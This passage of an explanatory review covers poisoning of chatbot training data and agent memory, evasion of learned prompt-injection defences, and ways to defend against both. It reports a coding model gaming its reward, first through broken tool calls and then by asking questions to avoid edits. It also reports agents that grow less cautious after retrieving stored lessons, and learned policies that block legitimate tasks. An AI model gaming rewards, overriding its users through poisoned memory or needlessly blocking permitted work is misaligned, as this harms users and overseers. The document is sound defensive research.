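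Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered most even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Here too, the attacker wrote the replies. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and in a separate experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened one. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

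### How much time a company has to check

Training in batches gives a company time to inspect the data before it affects anyone. Anthropic argues that this favours defenders against poisoned documents, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. The same applies to ratings, as long as the company uses the time to make these checks.

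That time is getting shorter in some products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor retrains a coding model on its users' behaviour and can release a new version about every five hours. For its autocomplete model, Cursor had earlier reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the next data. Shorter cycles let the company learn from how people react to the current version instead of an old one. In live tests of the coding model, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

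The process also produced two reward hacks. The model does part of its work through tool calls, such as commands to open a file. At first, Cursor threw out any example with a broken tool call, so the model avoided a bad score when it made a broken call on a difficult task, and training made such calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model started asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. KataGo's adversary had learned to stall for a similar reason. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

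Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because they want to get work done and will object when the model cheats. This seems plausible for programmers, who can usually see whether code runs. It is less convincing for conversation, where GPT-4o's users had rewarded its sycophancy.

### Filtering ratings and limiting users

A company may struggle to filter out false ratings before training because honest ratings are often strange too. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* points out that people disagree with one another and find some replies hard to judge. A single false rating therefore looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Two hundred ratings from one account, all praising the same unlikely claim, would be much easier to spot. Researchers are also working on training methods that tolerate some false ratings, as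 in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

Bursztein recommended limiting each user's influence on spam filters, and the same limit would make the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* harder. If a company used at most five ratings from each account on any subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100 false ratings. The limit would not have helped with GPT-4o, where the misleading ratings came from many people who each gave a few.

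Another option is to let a user's feedback change only that user's own chatbot, so that an attacker's misleading feedback would not affect anyone else. In its first account, OpenAI mentions plans to let people's feedback directly influence their own conversations. But the company could then no longer use one person's feedback to improve the chatbot for others, and a flattering chatbot could become even more flattering to the people who like flattery most. OpenAI says that its memory feature, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, made sycophancy worse in some cases.

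### Testing for a problem nobody has thought of

Tests before release have the same blind spot for chatbots as for spam filters. OpenAI can now test for sycophancy, but a false claim about an obscure subject is much harder to find. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed after the attacks. Live trials are not much more likely to find such a claim. If one prompt in a million concerns the subject, a million-prompt trial will include about one such prompt, and the user may not know the answer is wrong.

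A company could compare the new and old versions' answers on the subjects that appear in the new ratings, and have people check the largest changes. This would find a claim like the one about the wag more efficiently than a general test, because the attacker has to mention the subject to teach the claim. It would be less useful against insecure code, since the same flaw can appear in programs on any subject.

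If a bad update gets through, the company can restore the previous version. OpenAI was able to do this within days because the flattery was obvious to many people at once. A false answer that few people see could survive several updates, and restoring a clean version would then also erase what the chatbot had since learned from honest users.

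## Defences of AI agents that are updated after attacks

A company can check the ratings used to train a chatbot before it releases the next version, but an AI agent that reads email and browses the web may face a new attack at any time. Retraining the agent's model for each attack would be slow and expensive, so some recent defences leave the model unchanged and write a new rule when an attack succeeds.

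Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's wishes. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse.

Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that defences which stop a fixed list of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason to build a defence that also adapts.

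### How Self-Evolving Defense turns an attack into a policy

Suppose an agent that handles invoices reads a supplier's email containing hidden instructions and sends a customer list to a stranger. After the task, a judge reviews the full record of what the agent saw and did. The judge is a language model, and in these experiments it was the same model that ran the agent. It labels the record as harmful or harmless and, if harmful, adds notes on the harm, how the agent went wrong and which part of the record shows it. The system stores the harmful record with these notes, but stores nothing from harmless tasks or from attacks that the agent refused.

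The system then uses a language model to turn the record into a policy. This is a short text that names and describes the weakness, states when the policy applies, lists the warning signs and the right response, and explains how the harm occurred. In the example, the policy might require the agent to check that the user requested the transfer before sending customer data outside the company. The policy leaves out the email's wording, so it can also apply to an attack that is worded differently.

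Next, the system compares the new policy with its existing ones, merges duplicates, and groups related policies under a more general one. If it already had a policy about payroll files, it might group the new policy with that one under a general policy about sending private data to outsiders. The general policy could then catch an attack on medical records, which neither specific policy mentions.

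Before each new task, the system picks the three policies whose text is closest to the user's request, with no more than two from one group. It adds these policies and the general rules above them to the agent's instructions. The model's weights don't change. The system could miss a relevant policy when the user asks for something ordinary and the danger is on a page the agent opens later. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the system may fail to find or apply a policy when an attack differs a lot from earlier ones.

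### Results against defences that don't learn

Le and colleagues ran two automated jailbreaking programs against an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-source model. Both programs revise their requests in response to the agent's answers, up to a fixed number of tries. The table shows how often each one succeeded.

| Defence | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens requests | 98% | 40% |
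| SafeHarbor, which looks up stored safety rules | 93% | 35% |
| GuardAgent, which has a model check each action | 88% | 47% |
| DRIFT, which limits how outside material can affect the agent | 80% | 51% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 18% | 8% |

GuardAgent used the same language model as Self-Evolving Defense, so an extra model call doesn't explain the difference in their results. DRIFT was designed to defend against prompt injection, so its poor results against jailbreaks are unsurprising.

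The advantage was much smaller with models that were already better at resisting jailbreaks. On Kimi K3, attacker A succeeded 19 per cent of the time with no defence, 12 per cent against SafeHarbor and 10 per cent against Self-Evolving Defense.

On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection against agents that use tools, injected instructions achieved the attacker's goal 49 per cent of the time with no defence, 3.7 per cent with DRIFT and 0.4 per cent with Self-Evolving Defense. The attacks in this test were fixed in advance, so both defences would probably do worse against an attacker who adapts to them.

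Much of the improvement came from giving the agent records of earlier successful attacks, which alone reduced attacker A's success rate from 98 to 42 per cent. Turning the records into policies lowered it to 28 per cent, and grouping the policies lowered it to 18 per cent.

However, some attacks will succeed before the defence has learned to stop them. In one run of 100 harmful requests, attacker A succeeded with 98 against the undefended agent and 10 against Self-Evolving Defense. The earliest of those 10 came while the policy library was still empty. An owner can prevent some of these early successes by starting with a library built from attacks on a test system.

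In another run, with a different model, the researchers froze the library after the first 100 requests. Attacker B succeeded 23.4 per cent of the time with no defence, 13.4 per cent against the frozen library and 9.4 per cent when the system kept learning. Most of the benefit therefore lasted after learning stopped, at least against an attacker that saw only the agent's answers. Neither attacker could read the policies, and neither tried to make the system learn a bad one.

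### How CAITLYN writes and checks a rule

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scans outside material before it reaches an agent. Fourteen small scripts look for known patterns, which takes almost no time. If none finds an attack, a language model judges the text.

When an attack gets past both, CAITLYN tries to write a new script:

1. A language model receives a summary of the attack, including its length and keywords, and proposes up to three rules. It doesn't see the attack itself, which makes it harder to write a rule that only memorises the text. It does see a few similar attacks from the past.
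2. A fixed program tests each rule. The rule must catch every sample of the new attack and may flag at most one of five harmless texts.
3. A separate language model reviews the rule. If no rule passes, the process starts again, for up to five rounds.
4. A filter removes rules that are too broad.

When CAITLYN detects suspicious behaviour but has no sample of the attack, the new rule runs silently for a trial period. CAITLYN switches the rule on only if the rule makes at least one correct detection and raises no false alarms.

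An allowance of one harmless text in five is generous, so the last filter matters a lot. In the main experiment, 59 of CAITLYN's 77 attempts to write rules produced nothing. The other 18 produced 24 rules, and the filter kept four.

The researchers tested these four rules on 200 new prompt-injection cases with three agents. Attacks succeeded 77 to 80 per cent of the time before the update, about as often as with no defence, and 39 to 40 per cent of the time afterwards.

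This average combines very uneven results. On OpenClaw, one of the three agents, successful attacks fell from 73 to none in three groups of cases, but only from 81 to 77 in four others. The remaining 40 cases never worked, even against undefended agents. CAITLYN had learned from half of the 200 cases, but it can't have just memorised them, because in the three groups where the rules worked, they also stopped the cases it hadn't learned from.

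A separate test measured detection only on cases that CAITLYN had not learned from. As CAITLYN encountered nine kinds of attack one after another, its detection rate rose from 16 to 30 per cent, with false alarms steady at 1.6 per cent. When it received all the missed attacks at once, it couldn't write any acceptable rules.

### An attacker who can read the rules

Liang and colleagues then gave a language model the source code of the four rules and asked it to rewrite attacks that CAITLYN had blocked. The model had five tries per attack, and the only feedback after each try was whether CAITLYN had blocked the new version.

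| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Stayed blocked because the test's conditions ruled out an escape | 50 |
| Stayed blocked after five failed tries | 25 |
| Escaped | 38 |
| Total | 113 |

The rules still blocked 75 of the 113 rewritten attacks. In 50 of these cases, shown in the top row, the rules matched the attack's target, which the test required each rewrite to keep. These cases are little evidence of the rules' strength, because a real attacker may be free to choose another target. Of the 63 attacks that could escape, 38 (60 per cent) did.

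Liang and colleagues gave the 38 escaped attacks back to CAITLYN, which wrote one new rule that caught them all. After this one update, false alarms rose fivefold, from 0.4 to 2.0 per cent of harmless texts, though the researchers call this a minimal cost.

In the experiment with CAITLYN, the attacker could not read the new rule and try again. CAITLYN therefore recovered only against attacks it had just learned from, as Lowd and Meek's spam filters did, and KataGo's history suggests that new versions of those attacks might still work. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) summarises a 2018 review by Biggio and Roli as finding that patches redirect attackers' efforts without ending them. The experiment shows that CAITLYN can repair a known gap quickly, but the number of further gaps is unknown.

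### Poisoning the rules

If an owner agrees, CAITLYN also uploads attack samples and new rules to a central library for other owners to use, so an attack on one agent can help protect all the others. But an attacker can join too. He could submit invented attack samples so that the resulting rules block ordinary text, or submit a faulty rule that lets his own attacks through.

The review steps are meant to stop one participant from automatically changing everyone else's defences. Sharing is off unless the owner turns it on, and a rule from outside is never activated automatically. It must pass the fixed tests and an automated review, and a human expert must then approve it before other owners receive it. The tests can catch a rule that blocks too much of the sample text, and the expert may notice a rule with a suspicious purpose.

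Liang and colleagues describe these safeguards but did not test them against a full poisoning campaign. They note that the expert could still mistake a plausible bad rule for a good one, and that someone who stole an operator's login could bypass the whole process.

A defence can also learn a bad rule without any sharing. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) asks whether a successful attack can make Self-Evolving Defense adopt a policy that is too broad. It cites results for Membrane, a related defence that stores each harmful case beside a similar harmless one. At a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, the success rate of attacks on Membrane rose only from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8 to 15.4 per cent. These figures come from a test of harmful requests, not from agents using tools, but they fit Nelson's experiments with spam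 filters, where the attacker wanted good mail to be filtered out. The same weakness affects any agent whose memory outsiders can poison.

### Attacking one's own product

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated search for attacks on the company's browser agent, meant to find them before outsiders use them. The agent reads web pages, clicks and types on a user's behalf. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its automated attacker learns from its own successes and failures. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that currently work.

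According to TechInformed, this testing uncovered a new class of prompt injection, and OpenAI released a retrained model with tighter safeguards. All of this is OpenAI's own account. The most useful figure would be how often a newly trained attacker beats the updated agent. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Developers who use an automated attacker can learn from attacks that have harmed nobody, which is an advantage over Self-Evolving Defense and CAITLYN. But an automated attacker finds only the kinds of attack it is good at finding, so developers also learn from real use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter that its developers retrain on failures found in live traffic, with very little human confirmation. This shortens the delay before a repair but gives people fewer chances to notice poisoned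 data.

### Network defenders retrained against new attackers

Researchers can train both attackers and defenders in simulations. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) uses a simulated network of 13 machines, in which an attacker tries to disrupt a service on one server. The defender, a neural network called KEEP, had already learned to stop two attackers that follow fixed plans.

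The researchers gave attackers two new actions, overloading machines and a stealthier break-in that the defender detects 10 per cent of the time instead of 95. They trained new attackers to use these actions against the unchanged defender, then retrained the defender against the new attackers and the two old ones. The table shows how often the new attackers disrupted the service.

| New actions | Before the defender's retraining | After |
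|---|---|---|
| Overloading | 43% | 0% |
| Stealthier break-in | 71% | 8% |
| Both | 63% | 0% |

The old attackers still never disrupted the service, although the defender's overall score against them fell slightly.

Potteiger and colleagues do not report retraining the attackers against the adapted defender, and they leave continual learning to future work. Their results therefore show only that the defender can learn to stop a particular attacker, as CAITLYN did with the 38 escaped attacks.

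Testing the defender only against a poorly trained attacker can also make it look much safer than it is. With the simulation's standard scoring, an attacker with both new actions disrupted the service only 15 per cent of the time. The 63 per cent in the table came from an attacker that also earned points for completing each stage of an attack, under a scoring system the researchers designed by hand.

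### False alarms and delays

False alarms can outnumber attacks even when the false-alarm rate looks low. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 texts a day and ten of them contain attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, the defence would block about 40 harmless texts a day, and at 2 per cent, about 200. The rate also depends heavily on the test. CAITLYN blocked no harmless tasks in AgentDojo, but it blocked 13 to 19 per cent of harmless cases in a test where attacks came in users' replies to the agent's questions.

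A system that learns from its own verdicts can turn one false alarm into several. Some of the harmless tasks given to Self-Evolving Defense included suspicious-looking steps, such as paying an investigator through an anonymous website. The judge marked some of these tasks as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar legitimate tasks. The agent's score on harmless tasks was 66.9 per cent without policies, 64.7 with a frozen policy library and 63.1 when the system kept learning. This small loss occurred without an attacker trying to increase it.

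People have limited time to check false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the security logs of a large company. Simple pattern rules found 73 per cent of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the rules found only 1 per cent of attacks. A language model that reviewed alerts removed 90 per cent of the false ones it saw but also dismissed 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks.

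More training did not reliably help. Canale used reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, to improve a small model for reviewing alerts. In all six runs, the trained model wrongly closed more alerts about unfamiliar types of attack, between 43 and 86 per cent of them, compared with 36 per cent before training.

Careful checking reduces false alarms but takes time. Self-Evolving Defense can use a new policy on the next task. By default, CAITLYN starts writing rules at most once an hour and ten times a day, so that an attacker can't run up the owner's costs by flooding it with attacks. A shared rule also has to wait for a human expert to review it, and other owners remain exposed until then. This longer wait seems reasonable, because a bad shared rule could block legitimate work for every owner who installs it.

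### The same weakness in many agents

When many agents use the same rules, an attacker who finds a gap in one agent can exploit it in all of them, so attackers have more reason to search for gaps. Shared spam filters have the same problem. Keeping some rules private to each owner would reduce this risk, but owners would then learn less from attacks on others.

Agents can share a weakness through their models as well as their rules. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for how often one system makes a mistake and another fails to catch it. Ghanem applies it to models that write software and models that check it, but it also fits an agent and its judge. For each attack, let *a* be the chance that it fools the agent, and let *m* be the chance that the judge then misses the harm. Across all attacks,

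share that succeed unnoticed = average of *a* × average of *m* + covariance of *a* and *m*

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the judge. Suppose *a* and *m* are both 10 per cent for half of all attacks and both 50 per cent for the other half. Each averages 30 per cent, so if the failures were unrelated, 9 per cent of attacks would succeed unnoticed. Instead, 13 per cent (the average of 1 and 25 per cent) succeed unnoticed, and Self-Evolving Defense would learn nothing from them.

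Using a model from another company may not prevent shared failures, because different companies train on much of the same public data. Ghanem cites research finding that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, but labels as a hypothesis the broader claim that models used to build, defend and test software all fail together. A fixed program that checks for a specific fault is less likely to share a language model's failures, but it covers only the faults it can test for.

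### Limiting what an agent can do

Unlike the learned defences above, which have to recognise an attack as it happens or afterwards, a structural limit works even if the attack goes unnoticed. If the invoice agent has no means of sending files outside the company, it can't send the customer list to a stranger, however convincing the email is. An attacker who knows exactly what the limit is still can't get past it by rewording his instructions, and the owner can put it in place before any attack has succeeded.

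The main drawback is that the agent may no longer be able to do its job. DRIFT is partly structural, since it isolates outside material from the agent's decisions about what to do next. In Le and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the agent still completed 87 per cent of harmless tasks with DRIFT, compared with 90 per cent without it. On another test, AgentDyn, DRIFT reduced the attack success rate from 33 to 2 per cent, but task completion fell from 73 to 28 per cent. Self-Evolving Defense reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn to 0.5 per cent with no loss of completed tasks.

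Limits also protect only against the kinds of harm they cover. In a test with coding agents, DRIFT reduced the success rate of hidden instructions from 90 to 21 per cent, slightly better than the 26 per cent for Self-Evolving Defense. But when the user was the attacker, 91 per cent of attacks still succeeded against DRIFT, compared with 24 per cent against Self-Evolving Defense. Liang and colleagues tested a simpler limit that blocks risky actions such as sending email. It made almost no difference on their 200 new cases, probably because many involved planting false information, such as a wrong contact address, which an agent can pass on without taking a blocked action.

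There is a good case for combining learned rules with fixed limits, because learned rules can handle some attacks that no limit was designed for. Canale's final system combined them by letting a fixed policy decide which alerts the language model could close. The most serious alerts went straight to human analysts. The system found 61 per cent of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model wrongly dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new simulations, the model wrongly dismissed four attacks. The whole system found only 17 per cent of attacks of types held back from tuning, because limiting the model's mistakes did not help the earlier stages detect new types of attack.

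The strictest limits on agents should apply to actions that are hard to undo, such as paying money or sending out private data. Updating a learned defence after it misses an attack can fix its rules, but it can't recover data that has already leaked.

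## AI agents that store lessons from their own failures

Self-Evolving Defense writes a policy after an attack succeeds. Agents can learn from ordinary mistakes in much the same way, by writing notes on failed tasks and reading them before similar ones. Since the model needs no retraining, a new lesson can take effect on the next task. But anyone who gets a false note into this memory can influence the agent's work long afterward.

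### How a wrong total becomes a note

Suppose an agent has to add up a company's invoices for March. The accounting website has 35 invoices for the month but shows only 20 on a page. The agent adds up the first page and reports that total. Learning from this mistake takes four steps:

1. A judge, often the same language model with different instructions, reviews the record of the task. The website gave the number of invoices as 35 and the agent read 20, so the judge marks the task as a failure.
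2. The model works out the cause and writes a note: "A list may continue on further pages. Compare the number of entries read with the number given before adding them up."
3. The system stores the note together with the original request.
4. In April, somebody asks the agent to total the unpaid orders. The system finds the stored request that is closest in meaning and adds its note to the agent's instructions. The agent now reads every page.

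The fourth step usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This lets the system match "orders" with "invoices", but it can also retrieve a note for a task that only sounds similar.

### Reflexion, and trying the same task again

This method goes back to *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023). Their agent attempted a task, was told whether it had succeeded, wrote a short reflection on what went wrong and tried the task again. It kept at most three reflections at a time.

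One test had 134 household tasks in simulated rooms that the agent explored through text commands. One task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug from the desk where the lamp stood, went looking for a lamp elsewhere and failed. Its reflection recorded which desk the lamp was on, and the second attempt succeeded. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks. That was 22 percentage points better than the same agent without reflections, which stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

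On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, written reflections raised the agent's score by 8 percentage points more than just showing it its last attempt. But the agent was told after each attempt whether its answer was correct, and agents in real use often can't find that out. Some lessons, such as where a lamp is, also apply only to the room where the agent learned them. These results therefore mostly show that an agent can learn to do better at a task it has already tried.

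Developers still use the method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent with the same limit of three notes.

### ReasoningBank, and how much failures add

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, tested notes that carry over to different tasks. Their agent starts with an empty memory and receives tasks one at a time, without being told the true outcome. After each task, a judge marks the attempt as a success or failure, and the agent writes up to three notes on what worked if it was marked a success, or what to avoid if it wasn't. Before a new task, the agent gets the notes from the most similar past task.

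The main test, WebArena, had 684 tasks on shopping, administration, coding and forum websites. Ouyang and colleagues compared their agent with one that had no memory and two that used earlier kinds of memory. One kind stored records of past attempts, and the other extracted reusable routines from successful attempts. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed.

| Language model | No memory | Better of the two earlier memories | ReasoningBank |
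|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |

The notes raised the success rate on a test of fixing software bugs from 34.2 to 38.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0 to 57.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the gain seems to have come from successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0 per cent of the 187 shopping tasks without memory, 46.5 per cent with notes from successes only, and 49.7 per cent with notes from both successes and failures. Failures added 3.2 of the 10.7 percentage points, or about six tasks, and a difference that small could be due to chance. With the memory that extracted routines, the score fell from 44.4 to 42.2 per cent when the researchers included failed attempts. A failure is probably useful only if the system can work out what to do differently.

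The success rate on the same tasks fell when the agent retrieved more notes, from 49.7 per cent with notes from one past task to 44.4 per cent with notes from four. An agent's owner therefore can't make up for a few bad notes by having the agent retrieve more.

### When the agent misjudges its own work

If the judge had accepted the wrong total for March, the agent might have stored a note recommending the first page as a quick way to get totals. Such errors are common, as ReasoningBank's judge was correct on only 72.7 per cent of the shopping tasks.

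Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that success rates were similar with judges that were 70 to 90 per cent accurate, and highest with a fully accurate judge. On average, the system can apparently work well despite many wrong verdicts. But an average over many web tasks doesn't show how much harm a single bad note can do, for example one about a payment.

Wrong verdicts did more damage in Reflexion's programming experiments, where the agent checked its programs with tests it wrote itself. On one set of Python problems, 1.4 per cent of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 91 per cent. The success rate fell from 80 to 77 per cent on another set, where 16.3 per cent of the programs that passed were wrong.

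Shinn and colleagues also gave the agent 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language, and had it reflect on its attempts without any tests. It solved 52 per cent, compared with 60 per cent with a single attempt and 68 per cent with both tests and reflection. Without a good way to tell whether a program worked, it tried to fix programs that were already correct.

### Lessons that go too far

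A note can be accurate and still cause a mistake on the next task. *OEP* (2026) builds on earlier findings that agents tend to follow whatever past experience they retrieve, which spreads errors from one task to another. If the invoice agent notes that bills from one supplier have always been correct, it may stop checking them and pay a false bill sent by someone who has broken into the supplier's email.

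According to research cited in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), even true notes about a user can make an agent less cautious by making a harmful request look legitimate. For example, an agent that remembers its user is a locksmith might help him break into someone else's house.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this kind of problem "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. The term covers any case in which an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to unintended harm, even without an adversary.

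In their first experiment on memory, the researchers had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work through a standard set of software bugs three times and write down the strategies it learned. They then asked it for harmful programs, with and without these strategies in its instructions.

| | Refused | Wrote the harmful program |
|---|---|---|
| Without the strategies | 99.4% | 0.6% |
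| With the strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With the strategies, and told to treat them only as references | 66.9% | 13.1% |

In the remaining cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded by the test's standard. The strategies came from ordinary bug-fixing, so the agent had not practised writing harmful code. The results don't show why the agent refused less often. The strategies may have taught it to put finishing the task first, or a long list of coding advice may have distracted it from the request's purpose.

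For the second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories by hand, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. They then gave the agent a case in which the shortcut was wrong. In one medical case, an agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful action 71.8 per cent of the time on average. None did so without the histories. Telling the agents to treat the histories only as references reduced the average to 51.4 per cent. These figures are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every history to encourage one.

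They also let a customer-service agent build up its own history over 100 simulated conversations, testing it on ten questions after every ten. It behaved safely until round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Ten questions is a small test, but it shows that one misleading success can be enough to make an agent behave unsafely. Customers could also cause this on purpose by giving high ratings only after refunds, which would be manipulation because every refund and rating would be real.

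Agents can also store what they have learned as reusable programs. In 25 further cases, Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they could write a small program, followed by a similar task with a hidden danger. On average, eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time, either because the saved program had a security flaw or because the agent used it without the necessary checks.

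### Why a stored note is worth attacking

An ordinary prompt injection works only while the malicious text is in the agent's context. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a malicious note can stay in memory for months, and that the attack and the harm can happen in different conversations. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that this separation defeats any defence that examines one session at a time. Storing the note and later retrieving it both look like part of the agent's normal learning and use.

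The agent also receives the note as a record of its own experience. ReasoningBank introduces retrieved notes as "memory items that I accumulated from past interaction". Developers can train a model to be suspicious of instructions in a supplier's email because they come from a stranger. But once the agent has turned the email into a note, the wording may not show that a stranger was involved.

A false note can also lead an agent to write more like it. If the invoice agent skips a check because of a false note, and the task appears to go well, it may write a new note recommending the same shortcut. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that an agent's later notes can become so similar to the false one that a filter for unusual notes no longer flags anything.

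### What attackers achieved in the laboratory

AgentPoison (2024), the earliest well-known attack on agent memory, assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. In later experiments, attackers needed much less access.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked agents with only an ordinary user's access. Their attack, MINJA, relies on all users sharing one memory. The attacker words requests so that the agent itself produces and stores false reasoning. One aim was to make a medical agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data.

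Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on agents for medical records, shopping and general questions. On average, 98.2 per cent of attempts to plant a false record succeeded, and the agents followed the attacker's intended reasoning on 76.8 per cent of later test questions about his chosen subject. The rate for later questions ranged from 57 per cent on one set of medical records to 98.9 per cent for a shopping agent based on GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated questions hardly changed, except for the general question-answering agent, which did 10 percentage points worse.

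These conditions favoured the attacker. In the tests on medical records and shopping, the attacker sent 15 requests and other users sent 50, so nearly a quarter of the traffic came from the attacker. As the number of requests from other users rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent on one set of medical records but stayed above 80 per cent on the other set and for shopping. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also describes the settings as largely idealised.

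In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested an attack in which the attacker gives a data-analysis agent a document to read, such as the notes that accompany a piece of software. The document led the agent to build a memory of 110 supposed past successes, ten of which recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on the data. Of the 48 records the agent retrieved over 12 ordinary requests, 23 (48 per cent) were unsafe, although unsafe records made up only 9 per cent of the memory.

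This measures how often the agent retrieved the unsafe advice, but not how often it followed that advice. The attacker had also written the 100 harmless records, and the agent would run code from a stranger's document, which is a more urgent problem than its memory.

Neither study measured how long the effect lasted. Srivastava and He describe the attack as lasting until somebody clears the memory, which follows from the design, since the system never deletes old records. In a busy memory, newer records might crowd out the false ones sooner, as the medical results for MINJA suggest.

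*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents, which answered 91 to 97 per cent of tasks correctly with a clean memory. Poisoned memories moved 55 to 67 per cent of their answers towards what the attacker wanted. False information from tools or other agents did more damage than false information from users. But some attacks depend on unrealistic conditions. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), one attack on web-browsing agents works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent.

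All these figures come from agents that researchers set up and attacked themselves. The figures show that such attacks are possible, but not how often anyone uses them or how well they work against commercial products. The evidence of real-world use is stronger for poisoned spam filters, because Bursztein described actual campaigns against Gmail.

### Poison without a false statement

Even a perfect fact-check would not catch some newer attacks. In *OEP*, the attacker gives the agent experiences that are correct where they occurred but lead to a bad general rule. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes EvoBreak, an attack in which each task and each resulting experience is harmless on its own but the combination is harmful. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on agents that turn records of past tasks into reusable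 skills. The poisoned skill misbehaves only when a request contains a particular trigger, so ordinary use may never reveal the problem.

The lessons a defence learns can also be harmful in this way. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* reports that an overly broad policy in Self-Evolving Defense can still block the attack that led to it, so testing the policy against that attack would not reveal the damage.

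### Recording where a note came from

The most direct defense against disguised records is to store each record's origin with it. Srivastava and He suggest that the agent digitally sign each record of a task it has completed and checked, and ignore unsigned records. They did not test this. Signatures should stop an attacker from inserting ready-made records, but they would do less against MINJA, in which the agent writes the false records itself and might sign them too.

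*MemLineage*, by Ouyang and Hou (2026), also records which earlier notes influenced each new one. If a stranger's web page leads to one note, which leads to another, the system can trace the second note to the page and block sensitive actions that rely on it. This was the only defence they tested that stopped all three kinds of attack, and it added less than a millisecond per operation. The tests isolated the defence's mechanism, so the result may not fully apply to agents doing varied work.

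*Forget to Improve* (2026) found a similar benefit in small language models. When the system had no information about the notes' origin, about 80 per cent of attacks succeeded, whether the memory held two poisoned notes or fifteen. When it gave less weight to notes of doubtful origin, no attacks succeeded. Some attacks succeeded again when the attacker could forge a note's origin.

The downside depends on how the system handles untrusted notes. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a memory system that ranked these notes lower, and found no measurable difference from having no defence. Excluding them looked effective when they contained nothing useful, but useful lessons often come from outside material. The invoice agent learned about multiple pages on an outside website, so a rule excluding all outside material would have discarded that lesson too.

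### Checking a note before storing it

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) argues that the check should happen when the agent writes to memory, because a poisoned note can look like any other fact or policy when it first arrives. The simplest check is to limit what the agent may store. The invoice agent could save lessons on how to read websites but not on whom to pay. It would then never learn a useful lesson about payments, which seems an acceptable tradeoff for most companies.

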